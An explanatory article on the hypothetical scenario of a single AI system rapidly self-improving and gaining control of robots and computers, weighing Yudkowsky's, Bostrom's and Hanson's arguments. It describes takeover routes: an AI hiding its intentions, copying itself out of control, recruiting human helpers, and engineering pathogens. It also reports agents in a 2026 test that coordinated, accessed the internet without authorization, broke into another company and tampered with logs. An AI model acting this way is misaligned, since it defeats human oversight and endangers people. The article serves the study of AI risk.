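# Fast AI takeoff by a single system and the control of robots

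## The scenario, its steps and its terms

Fast takeoff by a single artificial intelligence (AI) system is a hypothetical scenario in which the system improves itself so quickly that no rival can keep up, and then gains control of the robots, factories and computers that do the world's physical work. It is one of several ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design better machines. Much of the current vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

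Research on the subject has grown quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counted 173 papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, with "recursive self-improvement" or a variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 153 dated from 2026. One of the year's more prominent papers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has more than twenty authors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and they call the evidence for this preliminary.

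Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, which leaves the rest of the world little time to respond. Bostrom used a stricter standard of "minutes, hours, or days". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider a takeoff that fast very unlikely now, because chips are scarce and training a new leading model takes about three months. They note that even aggressive assumptions produce a takeoff that lasts months.

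A local takeoff, or "foom", happens inside one project, which pulls far ahead of everyone else. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, notes that people often use "foom" and "fast takeoff" interchangeably. This is confusing because a whole economy could speed up together without any one project leaving the others behind.

### The five steps

1. An AI takes over AI research, and improvement accelerates. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. No program has to rewrite its own code for this; a company whose AI systems did the work of its research staff would qualify. Each generation of AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds the next generation. The raw material is compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Chan and colleagues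 estimate that a single leading developer already has enough compute to sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r: the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research input doubles. With full automation and no other bottleneck, progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady at 1 and fades below it.

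2. The gains stay inside one project, meaning one company or government programme. For that to happen, diffusion must be slow compared with the rate of improvement. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge and technology from a leader to others by copying, trade, publication, hiring or theft.

3. The lead outlasts rivals' attempts to catch up. Rivals can buy more chips and automate their own research. They may also resort to force, since the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive lead could push a state towards pre-emptive action. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning of people who expect the lead to last: once the pace of progress depends only on how good one's AI is at research, the gap between the leader and the rest can only grow.

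4. The lead turns into physical power. Better software has to become weapons, money, factories or machines. The routes that Amadori and colleagues collect from their sources include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, large drone swarms and the automation of key industries. Automated industry could set off an industrial explosion, which is accelerating growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. How soon that matters depends on the robot doubling time, the time a robot workforce, with its factories, needs to double itself.

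5. The system controls enough robots and computers that no one can stop it. What counts here is effective control, the power to decide what a machine does, whoever legally owns it. A warning from RAND, an American policy institute, shows the difference: millions of robots in ordinary use might be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. The owners would still hold the title deeds, but the source of the update would decide what the robots did.

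### Decisive advantage and singleton

Bostrom calls the lead that steps 3 and 4 produce a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period and on what rivals have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might give its holder a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems but not over competitors whose AI is only slightly behind.

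Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued over how large such a lead would have to be. One suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace, who ran the group, added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so.

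Suppose a team with a billion-dollar budget becomes 10,000 times as productive. Its output would then be roughly that of a ten-trillion-dollar economy, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the same discussion, called still a modest fraction of the world total. At 1,000 times, he said, it would remain smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that the team doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can overcome a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies, or steal faster than others create. The objection is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the team succeeding at conflict or theft against victims who would be defending themselves.

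The holder of such an advantage could use it to establish a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition is deliberately broad and covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. A singleton may be good or bad, and it may form gradually, with broad support, to solve problems that separate states cannot. The catastrophe at issue here is a singleton with an AI at the top whose goals conflict with human interests.

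### Why robots matter

Human workers can stop an AI system that depends on them for power, chips and repairs. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because it runs on electricity from a grid whose power plants need human staff. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, researchers at RAND also say that to threaten human extinction, an AI would need to be able to survive and operate "without human maintainers". They list three other requirements: the objective of causing extinction, access to key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

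*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) turns the condition into a milestone, reached when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra finds it plausible within five to ten years. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this estimate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and Lee thinks the milestone might never arrive.

An AI might seize a lot of power before it was fully self-sufficient, because it could get people to do the physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. But any of those people could refuse. Robots would remove the AI's dependence on people, so they matter more for keeping power than for taking it. The AI would still depend on computers, and would be vulnerable if others could switch off the data centres it ran in.

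### Speed, concentration and who is in charge

People who discuss takeoff often treat three separate questions as one: how fast AI progress is, how concentrated it is, and whether the winner is an AI acting on its own or a group of people using one.

Davidson and colleagues describe a "full-stack" intelligence explosion, in which AI improves software and chip designs while robots build the chip factories. It might start slowly, because new factories take years to build, and still reach a pace at which AI progress doubles every few months or faster. They expect it to spread power broadly, because it would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries. They expect power to become far more concentrated if software alone drives the explosion, because whoever holds the most chips and the best algorithms could pull ahead without anyone else's cooperation.

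Growth can also be slow yet concentrated. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models laboratories that improve their own AI and exchange little with one another. Small differences in how much each laboratory gains per cycle accumulate, and their capabilities gradually diverge. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism doesn't require a sudden jump. Bostrom allowed for something similar. A blogger's chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote him on the possibility that the leading project gains a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". A very fast takeoff still makes a single winner more likely, because it leaves less time for catching up, but it doesn't guarantee one.

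Amadori and colleagues distinguish two schools of thought that largely agree about the pace of progress but disagree about who ends up in control. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builders of superintelligent AI to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect the builders to lose control. Steps 1 to 4 can be the same in both cases. If the builders keep control, a government or a company's leadership holds the power at step 5, which could itself be a catastrophe.

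Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in a comment on Grace's post that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one faction on strategy and somehow ends up in charge. For a long time, outsiders might not be able to tell whether people were using the AI or being used by it.

### When thousands of copies count as one system

A single system is one AI model or agent. Because a developer can run the same model thousands or millions of times at once, the term also covers many running copies if they pursue the same ends together. If rival firms each use a million copies of the same model, and each copy faithfully serves its own firm, the copies are not a single system, because they do not act together even though they share a design and perhaps a flaw. This test resembles the EA Forum's test for a singleton, which must behave "roughly like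 a coherent agent".

A recent case shows how copies can cross this line without anyone intending it. In July 2026 OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their activity. While they worked together they came close to meeting the definition. However, the scenario requires a lasting common purpose, which is much more than coordination on one task.

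Models from different developers could also make a deal to act together. If this coalition of systems became powerful enough, it could form a singleton, which in Bostrom's account "need not be monolithic". This would not be a local takeoff, because no single project would have gained a lead over the others.

### How the steps multiply

The full scenario requires all five steps, so its probability is the product of theirs. If each step had a probability of 80%, for example, the scenario's probability would be about 33%, so a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. At 90% per step it would be 59%, and at 60% it would be 8%. A single unlikely step also lowers the probability a lot. With four steps at 95% and one at 20%, it would be 16%.

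Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is conditional on the steps before it, because the steps are not independent. The 80% for step 3 is the chance that rivals fail to catch up given that AI research has accelerated and the gains have stayed in one place. A lasting lead is more plausible when one project's research has already sped up many times over than under ordinary technological competition, so using a low estimate based on ordinary competition would make the total too low.

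Some other routes bypass a step, which raises the total probability. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage and stresses that they are not mutually exclusive. In one, AI makes up a growing part of the economy and people gradually hand over control, without any runaway project. Another possible shortcut is a hardware overhang, in which the world already has enough chips to run huge numbers of capable AIs when someone writes the software. The number of AIs could then replace some of the acceleration in step 1. If another route leads to the same outcome in one in ten of the 67% of cases where the main chain breaks, the total rises from 33% to about 39%.

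A catastrophe does not require the last step. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with that much power might act early, perhaps to protect itself from more powerful AIs, and kill hundreds of millions of people without being able to rule the world. An estimate of AI catastrophe in general should include such cases, but they should not count toward an estimate of domination by a single system.

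### Three positions

On the single-winner view, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed from ideas like Good's, the first project to set off rapid self-improvement could pass through all five steps before anyone else can respond. On the dispersed-power view, whose best-known defender is the economist Robin Hanson, progress spreads between projects, and robots and computers still belong to many owners who keep one another in check. On the compounding-lead view, a project can turn a modest lead into dominance, even if takeoff is gradual and its rivals are improving quickly too.

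## The case that one system takes a decisive lead

The case for a single winner starts from the idea that a machine good enough at designing machines could improve itself. Alan Turing expressed a version of this idea in 1951, when he wrote that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, dates I. J. Good's first statement of the self-improvement mechanism to 1959.

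Good gave the famous version of the argument a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper's opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building one early.

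The first step of the argument follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. The explosion also requires the process to repeat. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good implicitly assumes this, with one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee large gains. If the second machine were 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, and each later gain half the size of the one before, no machine in the series would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good also left open whether the explosion would happen inside one project or across many.

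### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

Yudkowsky took up both questions in late 2008, in a debate with Hanson in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts as a book. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in ability that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains the speed of such a takeoff by comparing it to compound interest. A friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. After fifty years he has received $25,000, plus the original $10,000. If he had reinvested each payment at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000. Yudkowsky thought human technology had mostly grown without this kind of reinvestment, because the human brain, which does the research, stays roughly the same while its products improve. In his comparison, an AI that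 improved its own thinking would be reinvesting, because each improvement would help it make the next.

Reinvesting improvements can still produce smaller and smaller gains. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Suppose it rewrites itself and becomes 20% faster, and that, unrealistically, the extra speed produces extra optimization in proportion. The next round brings the total gain to 24%, the one after that to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. Yudkowsky uses k for the amount of further improvement that each improvement sets off, which is 0.2 here. The process sustains itself only when k reaches 1, as a nuclear chain reaction does when each fission causes at least one more.

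In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already built a program, EURISKO, with a more ambitious kind of self-modification. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could alter those rules, including the rules for altering rules. It became champion of the space-war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones, even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people ignore most possible designs and focus on the promising ones.

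Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) places the decisive jump at the point when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite both its own source code and a standard AI textbook. From then on, it would be improving every part of the process that produced it.

*Hard Takeoff* also lists sources of sudden progress that don't involve recursion. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned improvements. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented a large number legally, it might have 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also benefit from the added computing power. Another source is unused chip speed. Chips in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the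 right software might suddenly think much faster than people do.

Seizing computing power is less plausible for today's leading systems than for the small program in the example. A model that already runs in some of the world's largest data centres cannot expand 10,000-fold because there aren't that many more chips to take, though a smaller expansion could still matter.

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy is with human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar gross anatomy, yet humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees don't, so a few final changes to a mind might enormously increase its abilities. In 2008 he called this only a light suggestion, though he went on using it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts Christiano's answer that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave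 large, easy gains in those abilities untouched for millions of years. AI companies are looking for such gains and will take them as soon as they find them. The essay concludes that the analogy should carry little weight, which seems right.

### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the question in a more general form. The rate at which a system improves equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If I stands for the system's ability, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, then:

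dI/dt = O / R

Suppose the system starts with an ability of 1, and one unit of effort adds one unit of ability a year when recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, is also 1. Its growth then depends on where the effort comes from and whether improvement gets harder.

| Assumption | Equation | Ability after 6 months | After 9 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers supply constant effort; recalcitrance is constant | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
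| The system supplies effort in proportion to its ability; recalcitrance is constant | dI/dt = I | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| The system supplies the effort; recalcitrance falls as ability rises (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | 2 | 4 | No finite value |

With constant outside effort, the system's ability grows linearly and reaches 11 after ten years. When the system does the work itself, its ability grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If recalcitrance also falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of the first year. In a real system, something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or a physical limit on computation, would stop the growth first.

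The "crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Until then, progress depends mostly on people and might look ordinary, which is one reason the single-winner view doesn't predict much advance warning.

Recalcitrance might also rise. If it rises in proportion to ability, growth is linear again even though the system does all the work. If it rises with the square of ability, the system's ability reaches only about 4.6 after ten years. The returns to research, r, express the same thing. Recalcitrance is constant when r = 1, falls when r is above 1 and rises when r is below 1. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level, among them existing hardware and how much a system could learn by reading. The equation is valid whether or not he was right, and only measurement can show whether he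 was.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues without measurements that a system that improves itself should either peter out or explode, because steady growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He calls this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that if nobody can predict the trajectory, nobody can rule out a takeoff of six months or longer. Yudkowsky replied that we may be unable to predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go and still know that the region it must pass through to hit Earth is small.

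Gradual improvement seems possible under a wider range of conditions than he suggested. As another commenter noted, exponential growth can have any rate, and 5% a year satisfies the equation as well as 5% an hour. The cases with rising recalcitrance also show that a system can keep improving for a long time without exploding or stopping.

Yudkowsky (2013) makes a better argument for expecting a break with the past in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He imagines researchers who think a million times as fast as people, so they get through a year of thought every 31 seconds and the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design the next generation of computer chips just because human engineers did. Eighteen months divided by a million is 47 seconds. That is too low, because experiments and factories don't speed up along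 with the thinking, but the example shows that a growth rate measured with human researchers needn't hold once much faster ones replace them.

### What deep learning changed

Yudkowsky has conceded that the 2008 picture was wrong about how AI would advance. In *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation* (2021), a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, he says that deep learning in the 2010s scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. Deep learning trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. The systems became useful across many subjects without rewriting themselves and without anyone programming an understanding of AI theory into them.

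He takes this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his confident predictions, and he kept the central claim. In the same exchange he distinguishes two stages that the 2008 posts tended to treat as one. AI might first improve because developers give it more computation or training, and he doesn't claim to know how fast that would happen. At some point it would pass a threshold beyond which it could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He is confident that this threshold is at most somewhat above the ability of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, and thinks it might be below the human level.

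This supports the claim that takeoff would be fast, but it weakens the claim that a single system would win. If several companies approach the threshold by the same expensive and visible method, the leader is less likely to be far ahead when it gets there. Christiano argues that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. That also makes a large lead less likely, since rivals would have mediocre systems of their own.

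In *Foom and Doom* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that large language models will not lead to superintelligence, but that a later kind of AI that learns more like the human brain will. He thinks this AI will have a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. Once an early version does something impressive, he guesses that reaching superintelligence will take zero to thirty more person-years of research, and he expects it to need little computing power by current standards. A small team could then produce a sharp jump in capability even without recursive self-improvement.

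Byrnes's version explains how one project could pull ahead of many large AI companies, because the others would have spent their money on the wrong kind of system. But the case then depends on an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The human brain shows that efficient general intelligence is possible, but not that thirty person-years would be enough to finish building it. And if language models can take over AI research after all, they may transform the field before anyone finds the algorithm.

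### Why the gains would stay in one project

In 2008 Hanson asked why computers hadn't let one group take over the world, given that people use them to design better computers. Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008) answers that a computer pioneer such as Douglas Engelbart still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company. He couldn't improve those products himself, and when they got better, everyone else could buy them too. The more of its own supplies a project makes, the more its improvements feed back into its own work and the less it needs to trade.

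Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to illustrate the extreme case. Molecular nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler imagined it, would build products by placing atoms precisely. A nanofactory that could make solar cells and copies of itself would hardly need suppliers. A small lead might then matter a lot, because the leader could use a new design at once without first building a new industry.

Fast thinking makes leads unstable in a similar way. Yudkowsky imagined a race to run emulations, software copies of human brains, at 10,000 times human speed. A team that got there a day ahead of its rivals could do more than a year of research in the first hour. Even a rival fifty minutes behind would be nearly a year behind in research. If the leading team used its first hour to raise the speed to 100,000 times human, it could do more than eleven years of research in the second.

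The leader could publish its discoveries, but Yudkowsky saw several reasons why it might not, or why publishing might not help:

- It would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a trick that made their own researchers ten times as fast.
- AI progress depends more on insights than nanotechnology does, so the gaps between projects would probably be larger.
- Different AI projects had little in common in 2008, so one system might be unable to use another's improvements.
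- Computers are scarce in a way that ideas are not. Many projects can use the same design, but an AI that seizes a computer can defend it against other AIs.

The claim about incompatible designs is weaker now than when it was made, because the leading developers train neural networks of broadly the same kind, and a technique that works in one laboratory will often work in another. The emulation example also assumes that research needs almost nothing except thinking. Training runs and physical experiments would add considerably to the hours in that example, giving rivals more time to respond.

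Yudkowsky accepted that there might not be a single winner. He thought nanotechnology might arrive gradually, with factories that made 25%, then 50%, then 90% of their own parts, so that no country would suddenly gain a military advantage. He also accepted that a 50% advantage wouldn't compound much for a group that got most of its research from outside. But he wrote to Hanson that humans could lose even without a single winner, because AIs from projects that stayed level and traded with one another might agree on a compromise and take off together, without caring what happened to people.

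### Why a leader might form a singleton

The holder of a decisive lead might choose not to exploit it, as the United States did from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* and argues that what restrains human governments might not restrain an AI.

One restraint is that people and states usually value additional resources less as they acquire more. In Bostrom's example, a state will not normally risk all of its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times as large. An AI that valued every additional unit of territory equally would be indifferent to that gamble and would accept it if the odds rose to 11%. An AI might also lack the moral rules that stop many people from pursuing their goals by any available means.

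A government or other group that sets out to rule the world may also split, or its leaders may fear that a faction will use the new power against them. Copies of one AI with the same goals would have less reason to fear each other. Humans also need a lot of resources to conquer and occupy territory, while an AI with a large technological lead might be able to watch and control a population with few.

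There is also a defensive motive. "Singletons Rule OK", another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, compares a single ruler with a world of many competing agents. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK*, he thought that people could create a singleton that wouldn't do nasty things, and that this might be preferable to having agents who could protect themselves only through constant defence and deterrence. A misaligned AI could reason the same way. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argues that surviving humans could build another superintelligence, which would be a real threat to the first, and that killing them would take the first one very little effort.

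These reasons apply to an AI that has large ambitions and is very likely to succeed. An AI that wanted something modest, or that had a 30% chance of losing everything, might do better to bargain. The scenario therefore requires a lead big enough to make resistance nearly hopeless, which is much harder to achieve than simply being ahead.

### From software to physical power

An AI that exists only as software needs some way to act on the world. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) addresses this with an imaginary dialogue set before humans evolve. A sceptic argues that brains cannot make complex machinery without access to ribosomes, the cell structures that assemble proteins. The believer replies, "They'll think of a way." The sceptic says this treats brains as magic fairy dust, but turns out to be wrong. The dialogue is a fair warning against assuming that the only routes to power are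 the ones we can list. But humans used stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years before they built factories, so the dialogue is better support for the claim that a new kind of mind will find a way than for the claim that it will find one quickly.

In the more specific accounts, the AI usually begins by recruiting human helpers, whether by persuading them, deceiving them, or paying them with money it has earned or stolen. Bostrom's book includes an example that Yudkowsky had proposed earlier. The AI works out how to design proteins with particular shapes, orders the corresponding DNA from commercial laboratories by email, and finds someone on the internet whom it can pay or trick into mixing the deliveries without ever learning what they are for. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple molecular machine, which builds better machines.

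In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky describes how an AI's behaviour might change. Early on it might plot openly, not realizing that its developers can see this and react. Once it realized, it would hide its intentions and wait. It might copy itself onto the internet, but might not need to if its developers trusted it enough to connect it to a protein synthesis machine when it asked. It would keep waiting even after its chance of winning passed 90%, since a short delay could raise that to 99.9999%. At the end of his scenario, microscopic machines have already spread around the world and everyone dies within the same second, with no visible war and perhaps no sign beforehand that anything was wrong.

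Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) for readers who found superintelligence hard to take seriously. It assumes AI systems with roughly human skills and bases its argument on how many there could be. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He writes that if a population of AIs comparable in size to humanity wanted to disempower people, that would be "a civilization-level problem" even if no individual AI was cleverer than a clever human. The copies could hack computers, make money, recruit human allies and set up sites out of reach of the authorities to build more equipment.

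This argument does not require an explosion in the quality of intelligence, which is Yudkowsky's most disputed premise. It relies instead on hundreds of millions of AI copies that share a purpose and can coordinate without being caught. The copies would also start out on computers owned by companies that could switch them off, so hiding early on matters even more than in Yudkowsky's account.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) restates the single-winner case for general readers and combines the two approaches. In its central story, a capable but not yet vastly superhuman AI called Sable copies itself out of its developer's control, gets money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments, and AI-run robots fill the jobs of those who have died. Human society already depends on Sable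 by the time it becomes much more intelligent and develops advanced molecular technology.

The book adds a plausible intermediate stage, in which people help to build the robots that will replace them because the alternative is economic collapse. It doesn't offer the story as a forecast. It argues that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, just as one can be confident that a top chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves. The comparison works only if the AI's real-world advantage is as great as the program's advantage in chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, but humans would start with nearly all the physical resources.

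### Is nanotechnology assumed rather than shown?

Nobody has built the tiny self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's ending, which he calls diamondoid bacteria because he imagines them made of diamond-like material. Critics say he has assumed the technology that makes the AI unbeatable. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the scenario by reviewing research on mechanosynthesis, which means building molecules by mechanically moving atoms into place. Its author consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experimental work.

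Supporters can point out that living cells contain molecular machines that copy themselves using energy and materials from their surroundings, so physics allows such things. But bacteria are the result of billions of years of evolution, and their existence is little evidence that an AI could design a different and more controllable kind within days. Thinking faster also wouldn't provide the results of experiments that nobody has done. Yudkowsky himself gave a reason for caution in *Total Nano Domination*, where he noted that Drexler's designs relied on any failing part doing so visibly, immediately and without side effects, but real engineering involves a lot of debugging.

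The objection succeeds against one of Yudkowsky's claims. He presents the nanotechnology scenario as a lower bound on how badly people should expect to lose, arguing that a superintelligence could do at least as well as a plan he can think of himself. This reasoning works only if the plan is feasible. He describes nanotechnology as a nearly certain capability, and anyone who doubts this should doubt the lower bound just as much.

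The case doesn't depend entirely on diamondoid nanotechnology, because an AI could do enormous harm with engineered viruses, cyberattacks and human helpers. But nanotechnology would affect how soon the AI could do without people. If the AI had it, it could replace the world's power stations, mines and chip factories almost at once, and would have no use for ordinary robots. Otherwise, it would depend on human workers until it had enough robots, which might take years and give its rivals time to catch up.

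## The case that power and ownership stay dispersed

Robin Hanson agrees that AI could transform the world quickly, but he doubts that one project could do this alone. He expects everyone's AI to improve together, much as everyone's computers have. In a restatement of his views that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and criticizes, he expects the world economy to go through a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. After that, the economy might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now.

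### One team against the rest of the world

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's book *The Age of Em* on what a local takeoff would require. A small team, with resources tiny on a global scale, would have to find a big innovation in AI software design that helps the team and its AI find several more. Within days to months, the AI would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing, and use that advantage to take over. Meanwhile, the rest of the world, including other AIs, would also be trying to innovate, steal and protect itself from theft.

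Whether one project can catch up with the rest of the world depends on how much faster it grows. Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's resources and doubles them every month. It catches up in a little over thirteen months if nobody else grows, and in almost twenty-seven if everyone else doubles every two months because they have similar AI. If everyone else also doubles every month, it never catches up.

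For a single AI project to win, its feedback loop must run much faster than everyone else's. Showing that better AI speeds up research doesn't establish this, because the same feedback operates outside the project. In his opening post in the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson pointed out that people already use tools to improve other tools, and that these relationships can form loops.

Hanson doesn't think a brilliant design could let a single AI system take off quickly. In his account, intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, and a system that does many tasks well needs thousands of good modules, each suited to a particular kind of work. Improving them all would take far more innovation than an effort the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. He compares the idea of one project doing this to a medieval blacksmith forging an entire industry by himself, when real industry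 needed thousands of inventions and people working in thousands of places.

Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use a technology, not from research laboratories. Systems with many interacting parts therefore tend to improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly of all.

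*The Age of Em* lists fifteen arguments against a local explosion in one sentence. Hanson claims, for example, that new proposals for AI architectures are increasingly rare, that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. If that last claim is right, we can learn little from Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees about what one clever machine could do by itself. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong assertions. Muehlhauser agreed, although he considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea.

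Deep learning has weakened the argument about modules, because one trained network can translate, write programs and answer legal questions without anyone building a component for each task. The network may contain something like modules, but it learns them together. Such a system needs a lot of human knowledge and computing power, and Hanson was closer to the truth about this.

That computing power is also expensive, so the leading AI developers are now large companies, and "tiny on a global scale" describes them poorly. In the example above, a project that started with 1% of the world's resources would catch up in half the time. No AI company has that much, but one could hold a far larger share of the resources that matter most for AI research.

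### Why an AI might prefer to trade

In the Foresight Institute essay *Singularity, part 3*, AI researcher and writer J. Storrs Hall considers the economics from the AI's point of view. He adapted the essay from a paper he gave at AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence.

Hall estimates that 30,000 people in the United States work in fields related to cognitive science. He assumes that together they improve their models of intelligence as fast as Moore's Law improves computer chips, which he puts at about 60% a year. One researcher then contributes about 0.002% a year, and so would one AI of human ability that worked on itself full time. Hall argues that the AI would improve much faster if it worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware every year.

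A more capable AI would face the same choice, because its suppliers would be improving too. It might become better at designing chips, but Intel would too, so the point at which self-sufficiency is better than trading keeps moving away. Hall says this holds even if the AI devotes all its resources to improving itself and only 300 researchers are needed, 1% of his estimate. Each researcher would contribute 0.2% a year, still far less than the AI could gain by trading.

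One of the more convincing arguments against a fast takeoff by a single system, according to Tomasik, is that an AI trying to become a superpower by improving itself would need to outpace an economy of seven billion people, along with its natural resources and physical capital. He observes that power-hungry people usually go into finance, lobbying or technology instead of trying to take over the world on their own, and asks why an AI would be different.

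Hall's calculation concerns a single AI, but an AI can be copied. He also considers a case in which all 30,000 researchers resign in favour of 30,000 AIs and spend their salaries on servers to run them. If hardware and software both improved at the rate of Moore's Law, the AIs would do the work of about 5 billion people a decade later. Hall calls this an upper bound on self-improvement.

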